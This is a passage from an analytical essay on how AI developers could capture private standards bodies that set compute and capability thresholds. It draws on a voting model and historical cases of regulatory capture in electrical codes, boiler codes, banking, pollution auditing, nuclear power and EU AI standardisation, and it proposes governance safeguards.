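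Only three of the experts discussed the use of AI policy against competitors. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry do not matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is a good point about rivals that need such a run, but it does not apply to a developer that reaches the same capability with much less compute.

If a rule burdens small companies more than large ones, that does not prove that the large companies planned it. Carpenter and Moss criticize two economists who found that workplace safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more, and who concluded from this that the rules were a device for harming rivals. Any duty with a fixed cost would produce the same pattern, even one that no company wanted.

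Companies outside the AI industry may also want strict rules. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, health care providers and others, who might all try to influence a central regulator. A board without AI developers would still need protection from these groups.

### Where pressure enters while the body writes the rule

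Companies can have the most effect before anyone drafts a rule, while people are still deciding which problem it should address. Experts named this agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Gondwe sees an example in Google's white paper, which proposes a new regulator for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and leaves most other harms, including those from automated hiring, to existing law. The division is defensible, since people who test whether AI models can help someone make bioweapons may know little about employment law. But once lawmakers accept it, nobody will write a threshold for the harms left to existing law.

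Companies can also capture a threshold through the *choice of metric*. Thresholds based on compute, test scores and revenue cover different companies, so a developer can publicly support strict regulation while favoring whichever metric exempts it. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have the statistics and can produce more of them. Officials caught up in a dispute over benchmarks may never consider how much risk the public should bear.

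Pressure on the *cut-off* is easier to see because the number is public. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by getting its compute threshold raised.

The *test protocol* and the counting rules get less attention, although they can have the same effect. Suppose a developer uses 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model. It persuades the body to leave out synthetic data, which removes 25 percent of the total, then failed training runs, which removes 10 percent of the rest, and then some of the reinforcement learning, which removes another 20 percent. The official count is now

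1.8 × 10^26 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 9.7 × 10^25,

and the model is exempt from a threshold of 10^26 that nobody has changed. Each exclusion has a plausible technical argument behind it. The same can happen in a hacking test if a developer may choose which of several runs to report.

*Exemptions* remove particular developers without changing either the number or the count. The same expert said that companies had pushed for a broad open-source exemption in the AI Act. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Wei and colleagues describe him as a known critic of the technology industry who joined the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Open-source software has public benefits, so some exemption may be justified, but an exemption whose conditions fit only one company is more suspicious.

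*Membership* determines who makes these choices. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list "standard setting in consortia" as a mechanism of capture, in which a group of companies develops and dictates practices without including others who have a stake in them. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would fit this description if only those three companies could vote.

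### Where pressure enters once the rule is in force

A standard-setting body can apply a threshold only if it has data and access to models. One interviewee complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, even though the industry norm at the time was to release such information. Another said some developers might be slow to answer official questions. Companies can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a model from theft, so refusing to publish a figure is less suspicious than refusing to show it to the body in confidence.

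*Funding* also gives companies influence. Gondwe notes that under Google's plan, developers would help pay for the regulator, provide much of its knowledge and sit on its board. He does not think this guarantees failure. Whether the regulator fails depends partly on whether a company can stop paying. If six members each pay $10 million a year to a voluntary body, a decision that drives two of them away costs it a third of its budget. A body that charges per member also has a reason to set the threshold low, because that brings in more members. Licensed regulators that compete for customers face a similar temptation, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that such regulators might work with AI companies to cheat on the government's goals.

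*Staff who move* between companies and the regulator bring expertise the regulator needs. They may also go easy on a future employer, or use their government contacts after they leave. The interviewees disagreed about how serious this already was. One expected such moves to become as widespread as in the defense industry, because a single line of law could decide whether an AI company survives. Another said that most leading figures in AI policy either have ties to the industry or would seek a job there after leaving government.

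Companies can also *delay updates* by prolonging the argument over them, even if they never win it. One interviewee suspected that companies were deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies. If a threshold is meant to track a fixed capability, delay leaves it too high. If it is meant to track the leading companies, delay leaves it too low, which those companies may accept because the duties still fall on smaller rivals. But thresholds also go unchanged through ordinary inertia, so a threshold's age alone is weak evidence of capture.

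A company can also *threaten to leave* a place that regulates it, or to keep its products out. Birhane and colleagues report that AI companies have withheld services to put pressure on regulators, and that German authorities have discussed withdrawing laws to remain attractive to technology companies. A member of a voluntary body can leave simply by resigning. The company may be telling the truth, because some duties would make a product unprofitable, but its warning is harder to believe if it accepts the same duties elsewhere.

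Pressure on counting rules, test protocols and the timing of updates looks like the most dangerous form of capture. It can exempt a model without changing the published threshold, so journalists and legislators have little reason to notice.

### How three firms would vote

Three firms have equally capable models, but firm A trained its model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, firm B with 4 × 10^26 and firm C with 8 × 10^25. They belong to a body that has to choose between a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, one of 10^27 FLOP, and an evaluation threshold that all three models would cross.

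Suppose that the duties cost each covered firm $10 million, and that a firm gains $3 million for each rival they cover, because they slow the rival down. Under a threshold of 10^26, for example, A pays $10 million and gains $3 million from B's coverage, for a net loss of $7 million.

| Option | Firms covered | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | A and B | −7 | −7 | 6 |
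| 10^27 FLOP | A | −10 | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluation threshold | A, B and C | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Company A is covered under every option, so it wants its rivals covered too and favors the evaluation threshold. Company B favors 10^27, which exempts it. Company C is exempt under either compute threshold and prefers 10^26 because it covers B as well as A.

Each firm could argue for its preferred threshold without mentioning its own interests. A could argue that capability is what makes a model dangerous, B that regulators should concentrate on the largest training runs, and C that compute is the only measure developers know before training begins. Disinterested experts make all three arguments, so the arguments alone do not reveal a firm's motive.

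If firms A, B and C each have one vote, no option beats both of the others. A and B prefer the evaluation threshold to 10^26, A and C prefer 10^26 to 10^27, and B and C prefer 10^27 to the evaluation threshold. If the body votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote wins. The chair can choose the threshold by choosing the order. Firms that foresee the second vote might vote differently in the first, which changes the winner, but the result still depends on the order.

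This cycle occurs whenever a firm's own duties cost it more than it gains from having one rival covered. If burdening a rival is worth more to a firm than avoiding the duties, the evaluation threshold wins. If the firms don't care about each other, 10^27 wins, because B wants it and neither A nor C prefers another option.

 

The result changes if only firms above the threshold are members. If the threshold starts at 10^26, A and B can vote and C cannot. If a tie leaves the threshold unchanged, B's proposal to raise it to 10^27 fails because A votes against it. But A and B both prefer the evaluation threshold to the current one, so they adopt it. C has no vote, and its payoff falls from 6 to −4.

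This is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, though C might well call it capture by two larger rivals. C's model is as capable as theirs, so if the rule is meant to cover dangerous capabilities, A and B have chosen the right threshold for selfish reasons. The rule has therefore not moved away from the public interest, as the definition requires for capture.

C is now covered and can vote. It joins B in raising the threshold to 10^27, which leaves A as the only member. A then votes alone to bring back the evaluation threshold. No real body would change its rule this often, but the example shows the problem with letting a threshold determine who votes on the next one. Thomas's design avoids this problem by having the supervisor set the threshold.

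The votes would also change if certification protected developers from lawsuits and that protection were worth more than the duties cost. C would then want to be covered, and A and B might prefer a threshold that excluded C.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Experts most often named agenda-setting (15 interviews), followed by advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings (13) and academic capture (10), in which companies influence researchers who in turn influence policymakers. Lobbying figures also support the concern about advocacy, as industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington in 2023, according to a count the paper cites.

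These numbers show which channels experts recognized, not how well each one works. The interviewers gave the experts a prepared table of mechanisms and asked which mattered most, and this may have made some answers more likely. The sample was small and not random, and nobody in it worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviews took place before any of the current thresholds came into force, so the experts had seen companies lobby over AI rules but not operate under them. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

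Birhane and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and evasion of existing law. The researchers also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent.

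How the researchers chose the articles strongly affected the results. They took 25 at random from a collection assembled by experts, and another 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the AI Act negotiations, between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, and the revolving door between government and industry in 24 percent and 5 percent. Companies probably lobbied at least as much during the summits, but Reuters was reporting on other things, and news stories rarely describe private meetings.

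The labels also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any labels they could not agree on. That discussion made the final labels more careful, but another pair of readers might have settled on different ones.

Many of the 249 instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The taxonomy includes exaggerated claims about technology, sponsorship of events and violations of copyright law, all of which can happen without changing a rule. It also counts companies' direct involvement in rulemaking only if they have no legal mandate for it. A statute that created an AI self-regulator would give them that mandate, so they could write the same threshold without being counted in that category.

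Both studies are useful as checklists for someone designing a standards body, but much less useful for estimating how often capture happens, which Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure. Neither study compares a threshold before and after companies lobbied over it, so neither can show how much the lobbying changed it.

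## What the record of private rulemaking shows

Courts and economists have studied how companies in older industries influenced private rules and the measurements behind them. In several cases, the evidence shows who paid for a vote or how far companies misreported their measurements.

### How steel companies won a safety vote

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body that had more than 31,500 members in the 1980s, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many American states and cities copy the code into law, and insurers, inspectors and product certifiers also rely on it. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, and the manufacturer Indian Head asked the association to approve plastic conduit as well. One of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members who attended the annual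 meeting.

Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and its sales agents to plan how to stop it. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits explained their objection at the meeting.

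The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Assuming all 230 recruits voted against it, it would have passed with 70 percent of the vote without them. The steel companies paid over $100,000 in fees and expenses, or at least $430 a vote. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but had not broken any.

A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court refused to treat the vote-packing as protected political lobbying. It held that following a private body's rules does not excuse such conduct if those rules fail to keep members' financial interests from biasing the result. Companies may still use accurate evidence to argue their case to the body. Two justices dissented, objecting that the ruling would expose people who help write safety codes to antitrust suits.

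The steel companies warned that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in tall buildings. The warning had some scientific basis, and the jury found that Allied Tube partly believed it. The association approved plastic for buildings under three stories in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The vote delayed full approval by six years, although a cautious body might have taken some of that time anyway.

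An AI standards body is likely to have a handful of members instead of thousands, which makes packing a vote cheaper. Suppose ten members would vote 6 to 4 to lower a threshold. If a large developer paid the fees for three friendly start-ups to join the week before, the proposal would lose 7 to 6.

The lawsuit is less likely to have a parallel in AI standard-setting. Indian Head could sue because it was a competitor that had lost sales. When developers set a threshold too high, they exempt themselves and put the public at risk, and competitors may lose nothing. Antitrust law may therefore protect a small developer from a threshold designed to burden it, but it does little for people who might be harmed by a model the rules don't cover.

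### How a competitor helped interpret a rule

Nine years before the conduit vote, a manufacturer turned a safety code against a rival without any vote on the code's text. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. It requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 it lost a major customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to a newcomer, Hydrolevel, whose device included a short time delay.

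John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurance company. A lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that, over dinner at a hotel, they had planned how to send ASME an apparently routine letter and get an answer that would help McDonnell & Miller against Hydrolevel.

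McDonnell & Miller then asked ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply himself. The reply, sent on ASME stationery and signed by a staff member, in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. But a cutoff with a delay could still meet the code if an installer mounted it higher, so that the fuel stopped in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers, and Hydrolevel kept losing business even after asking ASME for a correction.

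In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, although the society had gained nothing from the scheme and had not approved it. The Court reasoned that a standards body is best placed to stop people from abusing its reputation, and that if it were liable only for acts it had approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. Quimbee's summary of the case puts the verdict at $7.5 million after the damages were tripled. By then Hydrolevel had gone out of business.

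This case applies to AI thresholds more directly than the conduit vote does. A developer might ask a standards body whether text from an older model counts as synthetic data, or whether a failed training run counts toward the total. If the staff forward the question to a volunteer from a competing developer, or from the company that asked, the answer can determine which models count as above 10^26 operations. The published rule stays the same, so the supervisor has nothing to approve. The supervisor would have to see the interpretations as well as the rules, and the body would have to record who drafted each question and answer.

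### What banks did when they measured their own risk

Banks under the Basel II accord were in a position closer to that of an AI developer testing its own model. They had a chance to manipulate a rule that applied to themselves, whereas the conduit and boiler makers had manipulated one that applied to somebody else.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses do not fall on depositors. Under the older, simpler method, regulators set the capital required for company loans by broad category. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead, though the banking supervisor had to approve each model first. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a public formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement.

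The formula lets a bank hold less capital if it estimates a lower probability of default. For a standard company loan with two and a half years to run, on which the bank would lose 45 percent if the borrower defaulted, the required capital is about 9.2 percent of the loan at a default probability of 2 percent and about 7.4 percent at 1 percent. A bank with €100 million of such loans would need €1.8 million less capital if it reported a probability of 1 percent when the true figure was 2 percent.

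Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the effect in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using records of individual German loans. Each bank had moved its portfolios to the new method one at a time over several years, so the same bank often had loans under both methods in the same year. The researchers could therefore separate the method's effect from differences between banks and from the financial crisis, which was raising defaults everywhere.

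The default rates that banks estimated for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower than the actual rates that followed. Loans under the internal models had lower reported risk than loans still waiting to be moved to those models, but they defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that loan officers knew about risk that the official estimates left out and is hard to explain as an honest modelling error. Underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it. Large banks, which could afford to build the models, then expanded their lending at the expense of small banks that could not.

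A professional supervisor inspected and approved these banks' models, yet the gap still appeared, so approving a method is evidently not the same as checking its results. A model has many small settings, each defensible, and the supervisor sees fewer of the alternatives than the bank does. An AI developer has similar freedom in a capability test when it chooses the harness, the number of attempts and how to treat cheating.

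AI developers' risk estimates look harder to check than the banks' estimates. Thousands of companies borrow and some default every year, so researchers could eventually compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults. Catastrophes are too rare for that kind of check, so only a second test of the same AI model could reveal an understated risk soon enough to be useful.

Regulators kept internal models but came to limit them. Under a 2017 international agreement, a bank that uses its own models will eventually need at least 72.5 percent of the capital that the standard method would require. The limit is crude, but a bank cannot get around it by adjusting its estimates. A compute threshold could serve the same purpose for AI by keeping the largest models under scrutiny regardless of their developers' test results.

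### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The German evidence does not show whether an outside auditor would have done better than the banks. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, heavily polluting factories have had to hire outside environmental auditors since the 1990s. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal emissions could expect to lose the customer.

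Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 went on as before. The new rules changed four things:

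- The regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever the report showed.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at factories under the old system to check the accuracy of the usual audits. The usual auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys. The true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which suggests that some auditors took no measurements.

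Across all the pollutants, the usual auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than repeat measurements showed it. Under the new rules, the difference was about 6 points. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully when the factory was not their customer, so they evidently had the skill to measure correctly.

The factories then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules, a moderate improvement relative to how much emissions vary between factories. The biggest polluters accounted for most of the fall. The improvement seems to have depended on the regulator's power to close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. But the regulator had the same power over the factories under the old rules, and it achieved less there because the audits hid the violations.

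This case gives the best evidence of cause and effect among the six, because the factories that got the new rules were chosen at random. It does not show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. An AI body that copied only one change, such as random assignment, could not count on the same result.

The factories also differ from AI developers in important ways. Pollution can be measured physically, so a second engineer with the same instrument should get nearly the same reading, but a second AI evaluator may get a different score because it uses a better harness. That makes it harder to tell dishonesty from lack of effort. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign at random, while few organizations can test a frontier model for hacking or biological risk. The conflict of interest does carry over. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish on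 GPT-5.6 Sol, which put it in a position somewhat like that of Gujarat's auditors under the old rules, although METR disclosed the terms.

### Why nuclear companies policed each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the best-known success in private regulation, has an industry board and relies heavily on staff borrowed from the companies it inspects. The events in Gujarat give reason to worry about such an arrangement. American utilities founded INPO in December 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

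The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to license reactors and enforce legal minimums, while INPO set more demanding standards for how to run a plant. INPO still sends teams of about 20 people, many of them from other companies' plants, to spend around two weeks at each site. They watch operators work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice, and grade the plant from 1 to 5. The companies' chief executives learn one another's grades at a yearly meeting.

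The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the main reason this worked. After Three Mile Island, the executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could close the whole industry. Federal law also makes every reactor's owner contribute to compensation after an accident at any reactor, up to a maximum that is now more than $150 million per reactor. A badly run plant in another state was therefore a direct financial risk to every owner.

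The utilities' mutual insurer added to the pressure by requiring INPO membership and considering the grades when it set premiums. Because most utilities at the time were regional monopolies with regulated prices, they could share information about faults without helping a competitor.

Peer pressure still had its limits. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner began to take the criticism seriously only after the NRC closed the plant. The NRC ordered the shutdown in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a severe assessment of its senior management, and the company's top two executives were gone within months.

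The industry's record improved a great deal. American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. Plants produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. Output mainly measures reliability, but a plant that keeps breaking down is rarely safe. No American power reactor has had a partial meltdown since INPO began.

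It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners a reason to keep plants running. No comparable group of reactors stayed outside INPO. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which probably makes employees franker with inspectors but prevents outsiders from checking the grades. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimeters of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it.

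AI developers depend less on each other's safety than nuclear plant operators do. A disaster involving one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them, as one did for nuclear power. But developers compete directly for customers, and a company might hope to gain some when a rival's model causes harm. They have no common insurer, and no law makes each of them pay for another's accident. No agency has the power to stop AI developers' operations as the NRC can stop a nuclear plant's.

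INPO also never had to set a threshold, because the NRC's reactor licenses determine which companies are covered. Its record therefore supports letting an industry body write demanding rules for companies above a threshold, but provides no evidence on whether that body should also set the threshold.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU has already given private bodies a large part in AI regulation. In 2023, the European Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for the technical standards that will spell out the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. Their joint committee, JTC 21, set up in 2021, is doing this work. JTC 21 does not control the 10^25 threshold, but its work shows what can happen when committees turn broad legal language about AI into exact requirements.

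Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 percent of the 143 committee members it listed worked for companies or consultancies, while about 9 percent came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google all had employees on the committee.

The count shows fairly well who participates, but less well who decides. It groups consultants with companies, although a consultant may have clients of any kind, and it treats a member who drafts every week the same as one who seldom attends. National standards bodies cast the formal votes. European groups that represent consumers, workers and the environment have a right to take part in the EU's standards work, but not to vote. Attending is also expensive for everyone except a company that can assign an employee to the job for several years.

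Mueller and Yoo, who favor private standards, distinguish industry consortia from bodies that also include academics and civil society. JTC 21 formally includes all three groups, but companies and consultancies still supply most of its people. Formal inclusion therefore does little to balance a committee unless someone pays for academics and civil society to take part.

Critics are most concerned about fundamental rights. Companies had an interest in reusing the international standards they already followed, but those define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's own objectives, while the AI Act is about risks to other people. A bank that rejected qualified immigrants for loans could manage the risk to its own reputation well and still do what the law is meant to prevent. The Commission's research centre similarly concluded that the existing international standards would not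 be enough.

Hennessy and Mügge (2026) report in *European standardization in flux* that the Commission, by its own admission, intervened in exceptional ways and took an active part in working groups, especially on fundamental rights. Their study covers the EU's relations with three sets of standards bodies and draws on documents, conferences and conversations with Brussels officials and lobbyists, including ten research interviews. The finding is evidence against the idea that a government loses control once it delegates. But most of their sources would speak only off the record, so outsiders can't easily check who changed what. Hennessy and Mügge also warn that such interference may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standards.

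The standards are also late. The committees missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures intended to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. The measures let small groups finish delayed drafts and allowed some standards to skip the final vote. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed most of the high-risk duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

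The delay has innocent explanations. The subject was new, consensus takes time, and standards bodies often have too little money for the work, as Just Security points out. But the companies benefit whatever the cause, because they can define compliance for themselves until the standards arrive.

### The code of practice

For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act instead required a code of practice that developers could follow to show they were meeting their duties. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs to write it. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, signed up to comment on the drafts.

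That number is weak evidence of influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the large developers had a structural advantage. Model developers got their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants sent written comments and voted online for the questions they wanted answered. The Commission said it held separate workshops because the code was addressed to these companies. That is a good reason to consult them, but it does not explain why others should have less time with the drafters.

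The sharpest dispute was over which risks developers must assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested against making the assessment of such risks voluntary, and Reporters Without Borders left the process.

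The drafters defended the change by citing the Act, which limits "systemic risk" to risks specific to the most capable models, and a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one. That reading is reasonable, but it also suited the developers, so the change alone is not enough to tell whether the drafters followed the law or gave in to pressure. The final version partly reversed the change. Four risks are compulsory for every covered developer: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, and the subjects they must consider include fundamental rights.

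The final code also softened the requirement for outside testing. It requires independent evaluators in principle but makes exceptions, for example when a developer can't find a qualified one or when its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. Each exception has a practical justification, but a company that wanted to avoid outside testing would look to the exceptions first.

The code has each developer define its own tiers of risk in measurable terms and decide which are acceptable, much as the American state laws do. It sets no common capability thresholds. Nearly a thousand participants and thirteen independent drafters thus left the companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. They may have had little choice, given the state of the science, but the result suggests that having independent drafters is not enough to produce independent thresholds.

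The code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after its legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. This gives the code more force than a purely voluntary accord, which may be why so many companies accepted a text that some of them had lobbied against.

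### What the successes had in common

The table sets the six cases side by side, with the two Gujarat groups and the two European processes in separate rows.

| Case | Who had a stake in the decision | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical code | Steel companies, which paid for 230 voters | The board, but only for broken rules | Full approval of a rival product six years late |
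| Boiler code | A competitor's vice president | Nobody, until the reply had gone out | Rival's product called unsafe |
| German banks | Each bank, measuring its own risk | A supervisor that approved the models | Default risk understated by 0.5 to 1 percentage point |
| Gujarat, old rules | Auditors whom the factories chose and paid | Nobody, as a routine | Compliance overstated by 29 points |
| Gujarat, new rules | Auditors with a fixed fee from a central pool | Engineers who repeated the measurements | Overstatement of 6 points, and less pollution |
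| INPO | Companies that would suffer from each other's accidents | Visiting teams, with the NRC behind them | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, cause uncertain |
| EU standards (JTC 21) | Companies and consultancies, with over half the members | The Commission, which also joined the drafting | High-risk duties postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| EU code of practice | Independent drafters, with developers closely consulted | The Commission and member states | Ten weeks late, with thresholds left to companies |

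In both successes, someone who did not gain from a favorable answer directly checked what was being assessed. Gujarat's engineers repeated the measurement, and INPO's teams watched the operators. In the other two cases, the reviewers examined the procedure, although the problem was in the result. The German supervisor examined the banks' models, but that did not reveal how far their estimates would fall short of actual defaults. The fire protection association's board examined whether anyone had broken a rule.

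Both successes also had a regulator with real power. Germany and the Gujarat factories under the old rules had one too, so the power to punish is not enough when the information is false. Accurate information can also fail without that power. INPO had accurate information about the Peach Bottom plant for years but could not get the owner to act on it without the NRC.

The value of independence from the industry is harder to judge. INPO did well with a board of industry executives, apparently because each stood to lose from the others' mistakes. The EU's code had independent drafters but still left companies to set the thresholds. Formal independence seems to matter most where companies gain from one another's laxity, as they would if a higher AI threshold exempted several of them at once.

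The six cases are remembered for scandals or, in one instance, a celebrated success. They can't show how often private rulemaking fails, because committees that set sensible standards without dispute attract little attention. Only the Gujarat study used random assignment, though the German study comes closest among the rest. Both studies concern measurement, and both found that companies with a stake in the results, or auditors who depended on those companies, made errors in the companies' favor. The evidence against letting developers test themselves, or choose and pay their own testers, is therefore stronger than the evidence against letting them help write the rules.

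## Guarding against capture and noticing it

No single safeguard prevents every kind of capture. A board with an independent majority can still rely on test results that a developer picked, and an honest evaluator can still apply a cut-off that the developers chose. A body therefore needs several safeguards, although some have much better evidence behind them than others, and each makes the body slower or less expert.

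### Keeping the threshold in public hands

If a public agency controls the threshold, companies on a private board cannot vote on the metric, the cut-off or who has to join. Thomas gives the threshold to the supervisor. The Cato Institute gives it to CAISI, because it thinks a question that needs one uniform answer should go to one technical body. Hassabis leaves it to the standards body. In a September letter to the Senate from the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asks that government set all the binding safety standards for advanced AI, not just the thresholds.

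The argument for public ownership rests on incentives more than data, since nobody has compared how well agencies and private bodies set AI thresholds. An agency may also neglect its powers. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance. The SEC had checked whether the board had the right mix of members, but not whether they had conflicts of interest.

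Agency review adds weeks or months. It also exposes the threshold to politics, because a president who dislikes regulation could have it raised even if no company asked. A purpose clause that courts can enforce limits this risk. The agency should also control the counting rules and official interpretations, or the private body could use them to exempt a model without changing the threshold.

### Independent governors

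If most board members have no ties to developers, developers find it harder to win votes on the remaining private rules. Hassabis wants most of the board to be independent and wants it to include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Thomas would prefer governors with political judgment and experience of adversarial oversight, and would have them outnumber the industry's governors by two or three.

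The label "independent" can lose its meaning over time. FINRA's bylaws say that a public governor, its term for an independent one, must have no "material business relationship" with a broker-dealer. *FINRA Governance Review*, by Stoltmann and Edwards, points out that the bylaws never define the phrase. Its main example is William Heyman, who joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. The predecessor relabeled him "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006, though he still worked for the same insurance company. By 2017 he was FINRA's chairman. Stoltmann led an association of lawyers who represent investors, so the report is partisan, but its dates and job titles are easy to check.

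The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator calls this problem "composition drift". FINRA's current board may show signs of it, since FINRA lists former executives of Piper Sandler and Morgan Stanley among the public governors. Two former SEC division directors and the chief lawyer of a Texas teachers' pension fund also hold public seats. A past job does not prove bias, and a board whose members had never worked near finance would struggle to question its staff.

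An AI standards body should define independence more exactly, covering shares in developers, research grants and free computing from them, and how many years must have passed since a governor worked for one. That would rule out many of the best-informed academics as governors, but they could still advise without a vote.

Under Thomas's plan, each candidate for independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, so that the industry respects the winners. But on a board with ten industry governors, six could then reject anyone known to favor strict thresholds. In 2007 the Massachusetts securities regulator proposed that investor groups choose FINRA's public governors, according to Stoltmann and Edwards. An AI body could let civil society groups and universities nominate candidates, and let the industry comment on them but not veto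 them.

Committees that draft rules also need balanced membership, because a board seldom rewrites what it receives. FINRA's *Special Notice* (2026) describes one advisory committee that must draw at least half its members from outside the industry, and another that caps the share of members whose firms depend on a particular kind of trading. An AI standards body could cap the seats held by developers that a proposed revision would exempt.

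### The voting arithmetic

Thomas describes FINRA's board as having 12 public and 10 industry governors. With 22 votes, a simple majority is 12, so a united industry group needs two public votes to pass a rule. It needs only one to block a rule, because an 11-11 tie is not a majority. The public governors can overrule a united industry group only if all 12 agree.

A two-thirds rule requires 15 votes, so any eight governors can block a change. Industry governors could do this without any votes from public governors. A supermajority rule therefore protects whatever threshold is already in place, though it may look like protection against capture. If a threshold should track a fixed level of capability, it becomes too high as algorithms improve, and eight governors can stop the board from lowering it.

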